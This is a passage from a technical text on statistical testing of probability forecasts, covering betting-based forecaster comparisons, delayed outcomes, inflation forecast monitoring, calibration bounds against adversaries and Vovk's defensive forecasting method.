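### Comparing two forecasters

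Skeptic can also bet on which of two forecasters is better. Suppose A gives an event 90% and B gives it 70%. A's expected Brier score is lower than B's exactly when the event's probability is above 80%, the midpoint between the forecasts. The claim that A is at least as good as B thus implies that a ticket paying 1 if the event happens is worth at least 0.80. If Skeptic favors B, he can sell tickets at that price. Betting as if the chance were 70% multiplies his capital by 0.875 if the event happens and by 1.5 if it does not. If A is at least as good, the expected multiplier is at most 1.

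Henzi and Ziegel built their test on this idea and extended it to other proper scoring rules. Their null hypothesis is that A's expected score, given the information available when the forecasts were made, is at least as good as B's in every round. Rejecting it shows only that B was better in at least one round. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that B may still be worse overall. If B's expected score is slightly better than A's on Sundays and much worse on every other day, the null hypothesis is false and a powerful test will reject it.

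Choe and Ramdas test a different null hypothesis: at every point in the record, B's average expected score up to then is no better than A's. B may win individual rounds under this hypothesis, so a Skeptic who raised its stakes in those rounds could profit even if the hypothesis were true. Their e-process instead gives each round the same weight λ:

E = exp(λ Σ dᵢ − ψ(λ)V).

dᵢ is B's observed advantage in round i, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each dᵢ and the average of the earlier ones. The penalty ψ(λ) is (−ln(1 − cλ) − cλ)/c², where c is twice the largest possible advantage. It is just large enough that E would have an expected value of at most 1 if we subtracted B's expected advantage from each dᵢ. Under the null hypothesis, those expected advantages add up to zero or less, so not subtracting them can only reduce E.

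They applied this to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with the closing odds of online sports bettors. The e-value against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good on average was 2,979. With 95% confidence, though, the odds' average Brier score was better by only 0.0006 to 0.0027. An e-value measures how sure one can be that a difference exists, not how large it is, so even a negligible difference can produce a large e-value over a long record.

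The choice of null hypothesis also affected the conclusion when Choe and Ramdas compared two methods of correcting rain forecasts for Frankfurt. They found strong evidence that one method had beaten the other at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it had been better on average.

### When outcomes come late

Multiplying the results of successive bets assumes that each one is settled before Skeptic places the next. Otherwise Skeptic would be staking winnings it has not yet received.

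Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of two questions on the same day, and the two answers must be the same. A Skeptic who stakes everything on yes both times gets multipliers of 2 and 2, or of 0 and 0. If both forecasts are right, as they may be, the product of the multipliers is 4 half of the time, so its expected value is 2 and Ville's bound no longer applies. The average of the two multipliers is 2 or 0, with an expected value of 1. Averaging is safe however the answers are related, but it builds up evidence much more slowly.

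The problem is severe for tests that put all their questions to an AI system at once, as Wang and colleagues did in July 2026. Suppose all 287 forecasts had been 90% and every event had failed to happen. Each bet against an event could have multiplied Skeptic's capital by at most 10, so their average could not have exceeded 10 either. This limit is reasonable because, if a single hidden cause decided all the answers, a forecaster who gave the correct probability for each question would still see all 287 events fail to happen 10% of the time. To draw a stronger conclusion, the tester must assume something about how the answers are related, or ask for new forecasts as the answers come in.

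Regular forecasts with overlapping horizons allow a compromise. If a forecaster predicts inflation three months ahead every month, the January forecast is still unresolved when the February and March forecasts appear. Arnold and colleagues change the null hypothesis so that the next position is uniform given only the positions already known when the forecast was made. They split the record into three series, the first containing the forecasts from January, April, July and October. Within a series, each outcome arrives before the next forecast, so Skeptic can multiply the returns on successive bets. They then average the results from the three series.

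This gives a valid e-value at a date fixed in advance, but it doesn't let a tester watch the capital and stop at any time. News that arrives in February affects bets placed in January, and stopping in response to that news can bias the result. To allow constant checking, Arnold and colleagues record the highest capital each series has reached, average these highs, and multiply the threshold by e × ln(h), where e is 2.718 and h is the number of series. At the 1% level, the threshold rises from 100 to 299 for forecasts three months ahead and to 675 for twelve months ahead. With twelve series, each also gains only one new outcome a year.

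### A test on inflation forecasts

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used this method to monitor nine inflation forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Each month they re-estimated the models on the data up to that point and produced forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The US test began in 1986 and covered 470 months, and the euro area test began in 2010 and covered 175. For comparison, they ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional check of whether values are uniformly distributed, once on each complete record.

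The table gives results for one-month-ahead forecasts from four of the models. "Highest capital" is the peak of Skeptic's capital, and the p-values come from the conventional test.

| Model | US: highest capital | US: p-value | Euro area: highest capital | Euro area: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation stays the same | 1,870 | 0.16 | 1,210 | 0.66 |
| Autoregression on recent changes | 18,200 | 0.26 | 200 | 0.52 |
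| Average of recent months | 2 × 10³⁴ | below 0.001 | 3 × 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 6 × 10³⁰ | 0.31 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.16 |

The last model, which forecasts several economic series together, was far too confident. Skeptic's gains against it came mostly during the financial crisis of 2008–2009 in the United States and the inflation surge of 2021–2022 in the euro area. The conventional test, which weights all months equally, did not reject the model in either region. Grob and colleagues conclude that the simpler models were surprisingly well calibrated. That is fair relative to the last model, but Skeptic also passed the threshold of 100 against the first two models in the table in both regions.

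Skeptic's capital can fall even when the forecasts are still miscalibrated. This happened with another model, which summarizes many economic series by a few common factors. Its one-month forecasts for the United States were too wide in the 1990s, and Skeptic's capital rose to about 97,000. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too narrow, but Skeptic was still betting that they were too wide and lost money. Skeptic learns from the whole past, so it can be slow to adjust when an error changes direction.

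At longer horizons, the betting test often found less evidence against the forecasts than the conventional test did. For American forecasts that inflation would be the same twelve months later, Skeptic's capital peaked at 40, far below the raised threshold, while the conventional test gave a p-value of 0.003. That p-value is hard to trust because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent values, and twelve-month forecasts made in successive months share eleven months of economic shocks.

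### Bets that use side information

Suppose an AI system says 70% on every question. Half of the questions are about finance, where 90% of the events happen, and half are about politics, where 50% happen. If the topics come in random order, a Skeptic who sees only forecasts and outcomes will find that 70% of the events happen and has no way to win. A Skeptic who also knows the topics and their frequencies can bet as if the chance were 90% on finance and 50% on politics, and will multiply its starting money by 20 after about 30 questions.

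Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, developed this into a method for auditing quantile forecasts. If a shop's 70% quantile forecast is 100 sales, for example, there should be a 70% chance that it makes 100 sales or fewer. Their null hypothesis is that this chance is exactly 70% in every round, given the information the auditor has. The hypothesis is therefore stricter when the auditor knows more. They prove that an auditor with less information keeps the guarantee against false alarms but can miss errors. If the forecasts are calibrated given what this auditor knows, the auditor's expected log capital cannot grow, however bad the forecasts look to someone with more information.

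Their Skeptic sets each bet as a weighted sum of features known before the outcome, such as the day of the week, and learns the weights as it goes. They tested it on forecasts by Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, of sales at 1,115 stores in the Rossmann chain. A Skeptic without side information rarely rejected forecasts of the middle quantiles. Skeptics that knew whether a store was running a promotion, or whether the day was a Saturday, rejected them far more often. Adding features did not always help, because a Skeptic with many features takes longer to learn which one matters.

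A forecaster may lose to a well-informed Skeptic because it did not know about the promotion, so losing does not show that it is dishonest or reasons badly. If it did know, the loss shows that it failed to use the information properly, a fault that ordinary calibration tests can miss.

### When Skeptic fails to win

A Skeptic who ends with little or no profit has shown only that its particular bets didn't reveal a fault in the forecasts. When the AI said 90% and 80% of the events happened, a Skeptic who bet on 95% would have lost nearly all its money, but this isn't evidence that 90% was right. Interpreted as a likelihood ratio, the loss shows that 90% fits the outcomes better than 95% does.

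Small errors also take a long time to find. If an AI system gives each event a 90% chance and 88% of them happen, even a Skeptic who bets as if the chance were 88% needs about 1,400 questions for its capital to reach 20. After 287 questions, its capital would typically be 1.8. A tester who reports that an AI system passed should therefore state which bets Skeptic made, what information it had, and the smallest error those bets could have detected in a record of that length.

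The forecaster may also know how Skeptic will bet. Vovk and colleagues prove that if Skeptic's stake changes smoothly with the forecast, the forecaster can choose its probabilities so that Skeptic never gains, no matter how the events turn out or how little the forecaster knows about them.

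## Calibration as a game against an adversary

Calibration is the most common check on probability forecasts. Theorists test how much a good calibration record proves by pitting the forecaster against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. Each day the adversary looks at the record so far and picks rain or sunshine to make the forecasts look as bad as possible. A forecaster who can stay calibrated against this adversary can stay calibrated in any climate without knowing anything about the weather.

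### Expected calibration error

The usual score in this game is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster said p, and f(p) the share of those rounds in which the event happened. After T rounds,

ECE = Σ (n(p)/T) · |f(p) − p|,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used. Theorists often work with cumulative ECE, which is T times as large. For each forecast p, it takes the gap between the number of events that happened and the number the forecaster implied, and it adds up these gaps.

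In the earlier ten-question example, one fewer event happened than the 80% forecasts implied, and the 20% forecasts were exactly right. The forecaster's cumulative ECE is therefore 1, and its ECE is 0.1. The calibration part K of its Brier score is 0.02, because K squares the gaps before averaging them. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, notes that K lies between the square of ECE and ECE, so if either shrinks to zero, the other does too.

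Luck alone makes the ECE of a short record positive, even if every forecast gave the correct probability. Calibration therefore requires only that ECE shrink to zero as the record grows, which happens when cumulative ECE grows more slowly than T.

### Why fixed rules fail

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule that determines each forecast from the past, the adversary can work out the forecast before choosing the weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used this to show that no such rule is calibrated on every sequence. His adversary sets a chance of rain that differs from the forecast, for example 20% when the forecast is 80%.

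Dawid gave a simpler version in a comment on Oakes's note. It rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Days with the same forecast all have the same outcome, so their errors cannot cancel, and the ECE is at least 0.5 however long the game lasts.

Suppose a learner forecasts a (r + 1)/(n + 2) chance of rain after r rainy days in n. Against Dawid's adversary, its first five forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, and the weather is dry, rainy, dry, rainy and dry. This pattern continues forever, so it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and never when it is exactly 50%. A chart that pools all forecasts between 45% and 55% would still make the learner look well calibrated, because the forecasts approach 50% and it rains on half the days.

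Anyone who watched this weather could predict it perfectly. *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2006) points out that the sequence looks computable, yet the algorithm that produces the forecasts is always wrong. A different forecaster could predict this sequence, but its own adversary would then generate a different one.

Dawid's earlier theorem requires a coherent forecaster to be certain that it will be calibrated. The counterexample does not contradict this, because the forecaster gives the adversary's first n days a probability of at most 1 in 2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, nevertheless doubts that such certainty is rational. He proves that, for any fixed rule, the sequences on which it fails are typical in a topological sense. However a sequence begins, an adversary can continue it so that it spoils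 the forecaster's calibration, and can do so again after any later stretch of good results. This sense of "typical" does not measure how often such sequences occur in practice, where voters and investors may react to forecasts but weather does not.

### Hiding the forecast

Foster and Vohra found in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that the forecaster can win by choosing its forecasts partly at random. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose today's weather before seeing today's forecast. If the adversary could see the forecast first, Dawid's strategy would still work.

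A small example shows why hiding the forecast helps. Suppose forecasts of 40% have been followed by three more rainy days than they implied, and forecasts of 50% by three fewer. Today the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

- If it rains, the excess at 40% grows by 0.6 or the shortfall at 50% shrinks by 0.5, with equal chances. On average, the total error grows by 0.05.
- If it stays dry, the excess at 40% shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall at 50% grows by 0.5. On average, the total error again grows by 0.05.

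The adversary's choice does not change the expected error. An adversary who saw the forecast first could increase the error every time, by 0.6 if it chose rain after a 40% forecast and by 0.5 if it chose sunshine after a 50% forecast. The remaining growth of 0.05 is half the distance between the two forecasts, so closer forecasts would make it smaller.

The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts. There can't be too little rain after forecasts of 0%, or too much after forecasts of 100%, so somewhere between them the errors must change from too much rain to too little. If the two errors differ in size, the forecaster uses a biased coin to choose between the two forecasts.

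Hart recounts that several journals rejected the theorem without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true". Foster and Vohra wrote their technical report in 1991, and the paper appeared in 1998.

### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster. It begins with an easier game in which the adversary must reveal its strategy in advance, including any random choices it plans to make but not their outcomes.

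1. Fix the number of days T, and allow the forecaster only N evenly spaced forecasts. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. No probability is more than 1/(2N) from one of them.
2. Each day, the forecaster uses the adversary's strategy and the history so far to calculate the chance of rain. It announces the nearest allowed forecast.
3. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the ECE. Luck adds the rest. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from the sum of their chances by at most √n/2 on average. The worst case is when the forecaster uses all N forecasts equally often, so that each covers T/N days. The N differences then add up to √(NT)/2, which contributes √(N/T)/2 to the ECE.
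4. If T is at least N³, the contribution from luck is also at most 1/(2N). The expected ECE is then at most 1/N.

The forecaster in this game does well because it knows the chance of rain. The last step is to show that it can do as well without this knowledge, using John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. The theorem applies to games in which two players have opposite interests and finitely many strategies. If both may randomize, neither gains by learning the other's randomized strategy in advance. Since the forecaster can keep its expected ECE to 1/N when it knows the adversary's strategy, it also has a single randomized strategy that does so against every adversary.

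Hart warns that this kind of inference is usually invalid. For example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't imply that one woman is the mother of all children. The inference works here because the game is finite and the players may randomize. Without randomization it fails, as Dawid's adversary shows.

With N = 10, the theorem bounds the expected ECE by 0.1 after 1,000 days. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes a million days, or about 2,700 years.

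The proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) calculate that for ten days and forecasts in steps of 10%, there are about 10¹⁰⁶⁵ fixed rules over which the forecaster might randomize. Other proofs provide usable procedures, and Hart considers the one in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* the simplest.

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Multiplying the two contributions by T gives a bound on cumulative ECE of

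T/(2N) + √(NT)/2.

Allowing more forecast values reduces rounding, but it also divides the record into smaller groups, and luck evens out less within each one. The table shows the bound for 1,000 days.

| Allowed forecasts N | Rounding | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 22 | 272 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 158 | 163 |

The contributions are equal when N = T^(1/3), which makes the total T^(2/3). For 1,000 days, this gives ten forecasts and a cumulative error of 100.

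### A tiny change can ruin the score

ECE treats 50% and 50.001% as completely different forecasts, so it can jump after changes that no one using the forecasts would notice. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) gives an example. Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days and the forecaster always says 50%. The ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead shifts each forecast by a different tiny amount, so that no two are equal, each day forms its own group. The frequency of rain in each group is then either 0% or 100%, and the ECE is about 0.5.

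Pooling forecasts into ranges does not fully solve the problem, because a tiny change can move a forecast from one range to another. There is also no agreement on how to choose the ranges.

Two other measures avoid the jump. The smooth calibration error is

max over f of Σ f(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where yᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0, and f assigns each forecast a number between −1 and 1. The values of f at two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. In the betting game, f(p) is a number of tickets. The smooth error is therefore the largest profit that Skeptic could have made, choosing f in hindsight, if it never traded more than one ticket at a time and its stake changed only gradually with the forecast. If f could jump freely from one forecast to the next, the same formula would give cumulative ECE.

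The calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would have made them perfectly calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposed it as the standard for judging other measures. It never exceeds cumulative ECE, because replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated, and the total change is exactly the cumulative ECE. A relaxed version, which allows a forecast to be split between several values, is always between half and twice the smooth error.

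The learner that faced Dawid's adversary does far better on these measures than on ECE. After 1,000 days, its cumulative ECE is about 502, but its smooth error is only about 2.2. Changing all its forecasts to 50% would have made it perfectly calibrated, and those changes add up to only about 1.5. If 49.9% and 50% mean the same thing to the user, these small figures describe the learner more fairly, although they hide a pattern that an observant bettor could have exploited.

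### A forecaster that needs no luck

Under the smoother measures, a forecaster doesn't need to hide its forecasts from the adversary. In *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) describe a deterministic method whose calibration distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

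The method begins with an imaginary forecaster that can see the outcome before recording a forecast. Its possible forecasts are 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and it keeps a running error for each. Every day it finds two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained at least as often as forecast after the lower one and at most as often as forecast after the higher one. If it rains, the forecaster records the higher forecast, and if it stays dry, it records the lower one. Each new outcome then pushes the running error back toward zero, so no running error exceeds 1. With m + 1 possible forecasts, the cumulative ECE of this imaginary record is at most m + 1.

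A real forecaster can't see the outcome in advance, but it can compute the same pair of forecasts and announce either one. Its forecast will differ from the imaginary forecaster's by at most 1/m each day, or T/m in total. The calibration distance is therefore at most T/m + m + 1, and choosing m = √T gives 2√T + 1.

After 400 questions the bound is 41, so changing each forecast by about ten percentage points on average would make the record perfectly calibrated. After 10,000 questions, an average change of two points would be enough. The forecaster uses no information about the events except how earlier ones turned out. The forecaster also needs no randomness to defend against a Skeptic whose stakes change smoothly.

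### How fast the error must grow

Theorists describe each version of the game by how the error grows with T. An upper bound is a rate that some forecaster can guarantee, and a lower bound is a rate that some adversary can force.

The upper bound of T^(2/3) on cumulative ECE stood for more than two decades, until *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered it by having the forecaster deliberately depart from the true chance. Suppose it has rained more than 60% of the time after forecasts of 60%, and today's chance is 55%. A forecaster who says 60% anyway can expect to cancel part of the earlier error.

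Dagan and colleagues study these cancellations through a board game. Each cell in a row stands for a range of probabilities, and a plus or minus sign in a cell marks an error not yet cancelled. The first player points to an empty cell, which represents today's chance of rain. The second player may then erase plus signs to its right and minus signs to its left, and must put a new sign in the cell. On a board of n cells, the second player can ensure that at most about n^(1−c) signs remain after n rounds, for some small constant c > 0. This is enough to bring the calibration rate below T^(2/3).

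Their proof gave no figure for the improvement, and it relied on the minimax theorem, so it did not supply a practical method. Zhang (2026) provided one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, with a running time that grows roughly as T^3.5. Dai and Fishelson (October 2026) proved the first explicit rate below T^(2/3), T^0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Over a million rounds, T^0.66294 is only about 5% less than T^(2/3).

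An adversary who tosses a fair coin each day can force a cumulative ECE of order √T. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389. Their adversary doesn't need to see the forecasts. The true exponent is between 0.54389 and 0.66294.

### An adversary that makes corrections costly

Theorists now know the exact order of growth for smooth calibration error. Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can keep it to order √T, and the method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues achieves the same. Qiao and Zheng also showed that coin tosses don't force an error this large, even though the number of heads in T tosses typically differs from T/2 by about √T/2. If there have been too many heads, the forecaster can predict slightly more than 50% until the difference has gone, which keeps the error to a power of log T. The best adversary Qiao and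 Zheng could find forced an error of order T^(1/3).

In November 2026 Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, closed the gap, using proof ideas that came partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Their adversary keeps track of the accumulated error S, which is the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. It sets the chance of rain to

q = 1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3.

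The adversary makes every remaining day rainy if S reaches r, and dry if S falls to −r. In either case the forecaster can no longer reduce the error.

Suppose the game lasts 3,600 days, so that r is 20, and S has reached 8. The chance of rain is then 60%. To bring S down, the forecaster must forecast more than 60%, for example 65%. A Skeptic who buys 1/2 − p tickets at each forecast p sells tickets when the forecast is above 50%. At 65%, Skeptic sells 0.15 tickets at a price 0.05 above their expected value, for an expected profit of 0.0075. Against a fair coin, a correction of the same size would mean forecasting 55%, and Skeptic's expected profit would be only 0.0025.

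The forecaster therefore has two bad options. It can let S drift to the limit, or it can keep correcting S and lose steadily to this Skeptic. Ji and Gu prove that whatever the forecaster does, its expected smooth error is at least (9/155)√T. They also show that for each forecaster, some sequence fixed in advance forces the same error. Since the calibration distance is at least half the smooth error, it must also grow at least as fast as √T.

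The table shows the rates as of late 2026.

| Cumulative measure | A forecaster can guarantee | An adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.66294 (Dai and Fishelson) | T^0.54389 (Dagan and colleagues) |
| Smooth calibration error | √T (Qiao and Zheng) | √T (Ji and Gu) |
| Calibration distance | √T (Qiao and Zheng) | √T (Ji and Gu) |

These rates leave out constant factors, which can be large. After 10,000 rounds, a forecaster can guarantee a calibration distance of at most 201, and an adversary can force one of at least 2.9. Both bounds are of order √T, but the first is about 69 times the second. A tester therefore can't use T^0.66294 to calculate how much error to tolerate or how many questions a test needs. The rates also describe play against the worst possible adversary, and an ordinary set of questions may be much easier.

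### Calibration in many groups at once

A forecaster can be calibrated overall but badly wrong on particular kinds of questions, like the AI system that forecast 70% on every question, whether about finance or politics. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many groups. Groups can overlap, and they may depend on the forecast as well as on the question. The error for one group is the cumulative ECE over that group's rounds, and the multicalibration error is the largest of these. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2018 as a standard of fairness, so that a risk score would mean the same thing for different groups of people.

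A forecaster can also meet this stricter standard without knowing anything about the events. Known methods keep the error to about T^(2/3) times the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from ten groups to a thousand raises this bound by only about 70%.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that no method can improve on a multicalibration error of T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. In the proof, the forecaster is told the correct chance of every event, and these chances cycle through about T^(1/3) values between 25% and 75%. The rounds fall into three groups, according to whether the forecast is well above, well below or close to the correct chance.

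Under ordinary calibration, a forecaster could cancel an earlier error by deliberately forecasting too high or too low. This doesn't help under multicalibration, because forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low fall into separate groups, so their errors can't offset each other. If the forecaster stays close to the correct probabilities, random variation produces an error of about √(T/m) at each of the m forecast values. With m = T^(1/3), these errors add up to about T^(2/3). Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than ordinary calibration, where a forecaster can do better than T^(2/3).

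The result depends on groups defined partly by the forecasts. With a few fixed groups that depend only on the question, such as finance and politics, the forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each combination of groups. The error then grows no faster than in ordinary calibration. If the number of groups grows as the cube of log T, the T^(2/3) limit applies again.

### Calibration without knowledge

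Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration alone cannot distinguish a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge from one who knows the law behind the weather. Checking calibration on more subsequences does not change this. They cite a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that, for any countable list of rules for picking out rounds, one randomized method is calibrated in the long run on the rounds each rule picks out. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out. The argument behind Hart's proof also extends from calibration to a much wider class of tests.

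A long record of good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the events, because the forecaster may only have been correcting its past errors. Users can still rely on the stated frequencies, but the refinement part of the Brier score is a better measure of what the forecaster knows.

The methods in this section need feedback. A forecaster that must submit all T forecasts before any answer arrives cannot guarantee calibration. Suppose the forecasts add up to F. The cumulative ECE will be T − F if every event happens and F if none does, and at least one of these is T/2 or more. The agents in the July 2026 test by Wang and colleagues were in this position, so they could not have obtained their calibration by correcting past errors. An agent with only a little knowledge could still have been well calibrated by correctly guessing the overall frequency of yes answers and stating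 it every time.

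## Defensive forecasting: predictions built to pass a test

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can stay calibrated by correcting its past errors. In 2005 Vovk and colleagues proved that a similar method, which they called defensive forecasting, passes a much wider class of tests. If Skeptic announces before each forecast how its stake will depend on the stated probability, and the stake changes continuously with that probability, the forecaster can always choose a probability at which Skeptic cannot gain.

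### The theorem and its proof

The game is the same as before, except that Skeptic moves first by announcing a continuous function S. The forecaster then states a price p, and Skeptic must buy S(p) tickets at that price, or sell −S(p) tickets if S(p) is negative. When the outcome y is revealed, Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

The theorem says that the forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from ever rising, whatever the outcomes are. There are three cases.

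- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster states that p, and Skeptic places no bet.
- If S is positive everywhere, Skeptic will buy at any price. The forecaster says 100%, so Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that return at most 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, Skeptic will sell at any price. The forecaster says 0%, so Skeptic receives nothing for tickets on which it may have to pay out.

A continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so there is no fourth case.

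Every bet implies a probability different from the stated one, and Skeptic abstains only when its own probability equals the stated one. In the first case, the forecaster therefore states a number that Skeptic will agree with once it hears it. For example, a Skeptic who will buy 0.6 − p tickets thinks the chance is 60%, so the forecaster says 60%. To find the number, the forecaster tries 50%, keeps the half of the range in which S must change sign, and repeats the process with the midpoint of that half. Ten halvings locate the number to within a tenth of a percentage point.

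Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to a 1976 lemma by Leonid Levin. Levin proved that for any statistical test of a certain broad kind, some probability distribution passes the test whatever happens. But his ideal strategy must pass the most powerful test of this kind, and no computer program can carry it out. The betting version uses weaker tests, so a computer can produce its forecasts.

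### A weak test produces silly forecasts

The forecasts are only as sensible as the test they are built to pass. If a judge checks only that the average forecast matches the event's overall frequency, Skeptic's stake depends on past errors but not on the current forecast. S is then a constant, so the forecaster always gives 0% or 100%.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) works out what this forecaster does. It starts with 0%. After that, it forecasts 100% if more events have happened than it forecast, and 0% otherwise. If the first event happens, the forecaster is one event short and forecasts 100% next; if not, it forecasts 0% again. The same pattern continues, so each forecast after the first repeats the previous outcome. The forecasts over T rounds therefore have the same sum as the first T − 1 outcomes, and the average forecast differs from the observed frequency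 by yₜ/T, where yₜ is the last outcome. This difference is at most 1/T.

After 1,000 rounds, the error on this test is at most 0.001. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with a rainy one, the forecaster is completely wrong every day and has the worst possible Brier score, 1.

### The K29 algorithm

To get calibrated forecasts, the forecaster needs an opponent who checks each level of probability separately. Vovk and colleagues imagine a Skeptic with many small accounts, each of which bets only when the forecast is near a particular value. Half of the accounts bet on the event and half against it. As the stakes become very small, Skeptic's combined rule becomes proportional to

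S(p) = Σ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds. The function k, called a kernel, measures how close two forecasts are. Vovk and colleagues use

k(p, q) = exp(−(p − q)²/(4σ²)),

which is 1 when p and q are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. S(p) therefore adds up the past errors, giving most weight to forecasts near p. If it has rained more often than the forecaster said at around 30%, S(0.3) is positive. The algorithm, called K29, looks for a probability around which the past errors cancel.

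The first few rounds can be worked by hand. Let 4σ² be 0.25, which makes the kernel quite wide.

1. There are no past errors, so S is zero everywhere and any forecast will do. The forecaster says 50%. It rains, which leaves an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. Now S(p) = 0.5 exp(−(p − 0.5)²/0.25). This is positive for every p, so the forecaster says 100%. It stays dry, which leaves an error of −1.
3. Now S(p) = 0.5 exp(−(p − 0.5)²/0.25) − exp(−(p − 1)²/0.25). It is 0.17 at p = 0 and −0.82 at p = 1, so there is a zero in between. Setting the two terms equal and taking logarithms gives 4(0.75 − p) = ln 2, so p is about 0.58.

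The fourth forecast is about 75% if the third day is rainy and about 7% if it is dry. Nobody who believed in a stable climate would react so strongly to one day's weather. K29 chooses each forecast to cancel errors, which can require big jumps when the record is short. Its forecasts become steadier as the record grows.

Vovk and colleagues tried K29 with a much narrower kernel (σ = 0.01) on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of the learner who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r events in n rounds. Then they added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts did not anticipate either change, but they fell fairly quickly after the first and rose after the second, stalling for a while around 50%. K29 adjusted sooner than the learner, who gives every round equal weight and so would forecast about 25% at the end of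 the zeros and only about 50% at the end of the ones.

The kernel can also compare the questions themselves. If it gives a higher value to two finance questions than to a finance question and a politics question, errors on finance will mostly affect later forecasts about finance. This lets K29 use side information, which a forecaster can ignore and still be calibrated.

### Why continuity and the order of moves matter

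K29 is a fixed rule, so the Oakes–Dawid adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, can make K29 miss every time. With the wide kernel from the worked example, its first five forecasts would be 50%, 0%, 42%, 93% and 49.5%. Vovk and colleagues explain that if the forecaster defends against arbitrarily narrow continuous tests around every probability, its forecasts must converge to 50%. It may forecast 49.99% before a rainy day and 50.01% before a dry one. The adversary's rule jumps at exactly 50%, but a continuous stake is nearly the same on both sides, so it can't detect the failure. An observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision can't detect it either.

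A Skeptic whose stake may jump can easily profit. For example, it can buy one ticket when the forecast is below 50% and sell one otherwise. The proof fails for this rule because the stake changes sign without ever being zero. When this adversary chooses the weather, Skeptic gains at least 0.5 every round. If the stake instead falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, the forecaster says 50% and Skeptic gains nothing.

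The order of moves matters for the same reason. A Skeptic who sees the forecast before committing to any rule can act as if its rule jumped. The forecaster can defend against such a Skeptic by randomizing, as in the calibration game. Perdomo and Recht show that a little randomness is enough. The forecaster runs a smooth version of the method, then randomly rounds each result to one of two neighbouring values. For example, to round 89% to a multiple of 5%, it says 90% four times out of five and 85% otherwise.

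Keeping a smooth test secret only partly prevents a forecaster from defending against it. A forecaster who can list 100 continuous strategies that Skeptic might use can treat them as a single Skeptic who has split its capital evenly among 100 accounts, one for each strategy. The forecaster can then keep the total from rising, so no account can grow to more than 100 times its starting value. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's, since a tester who uses one of the strategies might still multiply its capital by 20. But capital grows exponentially against a forecaster with a persistent fault, so a ceiling of 100 times the starting value is a severe limit over a long record. Secrecy helps the tester more if the forecaster cannot guess what kind of strategy to defend against.

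Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous testing strategy. If they are right, a forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy any such result that a tester announces.

### Outcomes that look as if the forecasts produced them

Perdomo and Recht put the method in a more general form. The judge lists the quantities to check, Φ(x, p), where x is whatever the forecaster knows about the question. The list might contain the number 1 (to check the overall average), the forecast p itself, and the day's air pressure. For each quantity, the forecaster keeps a running total of that quantity times the error y − p. Call the list of totals V. Before each forecast, it looks for a p such that

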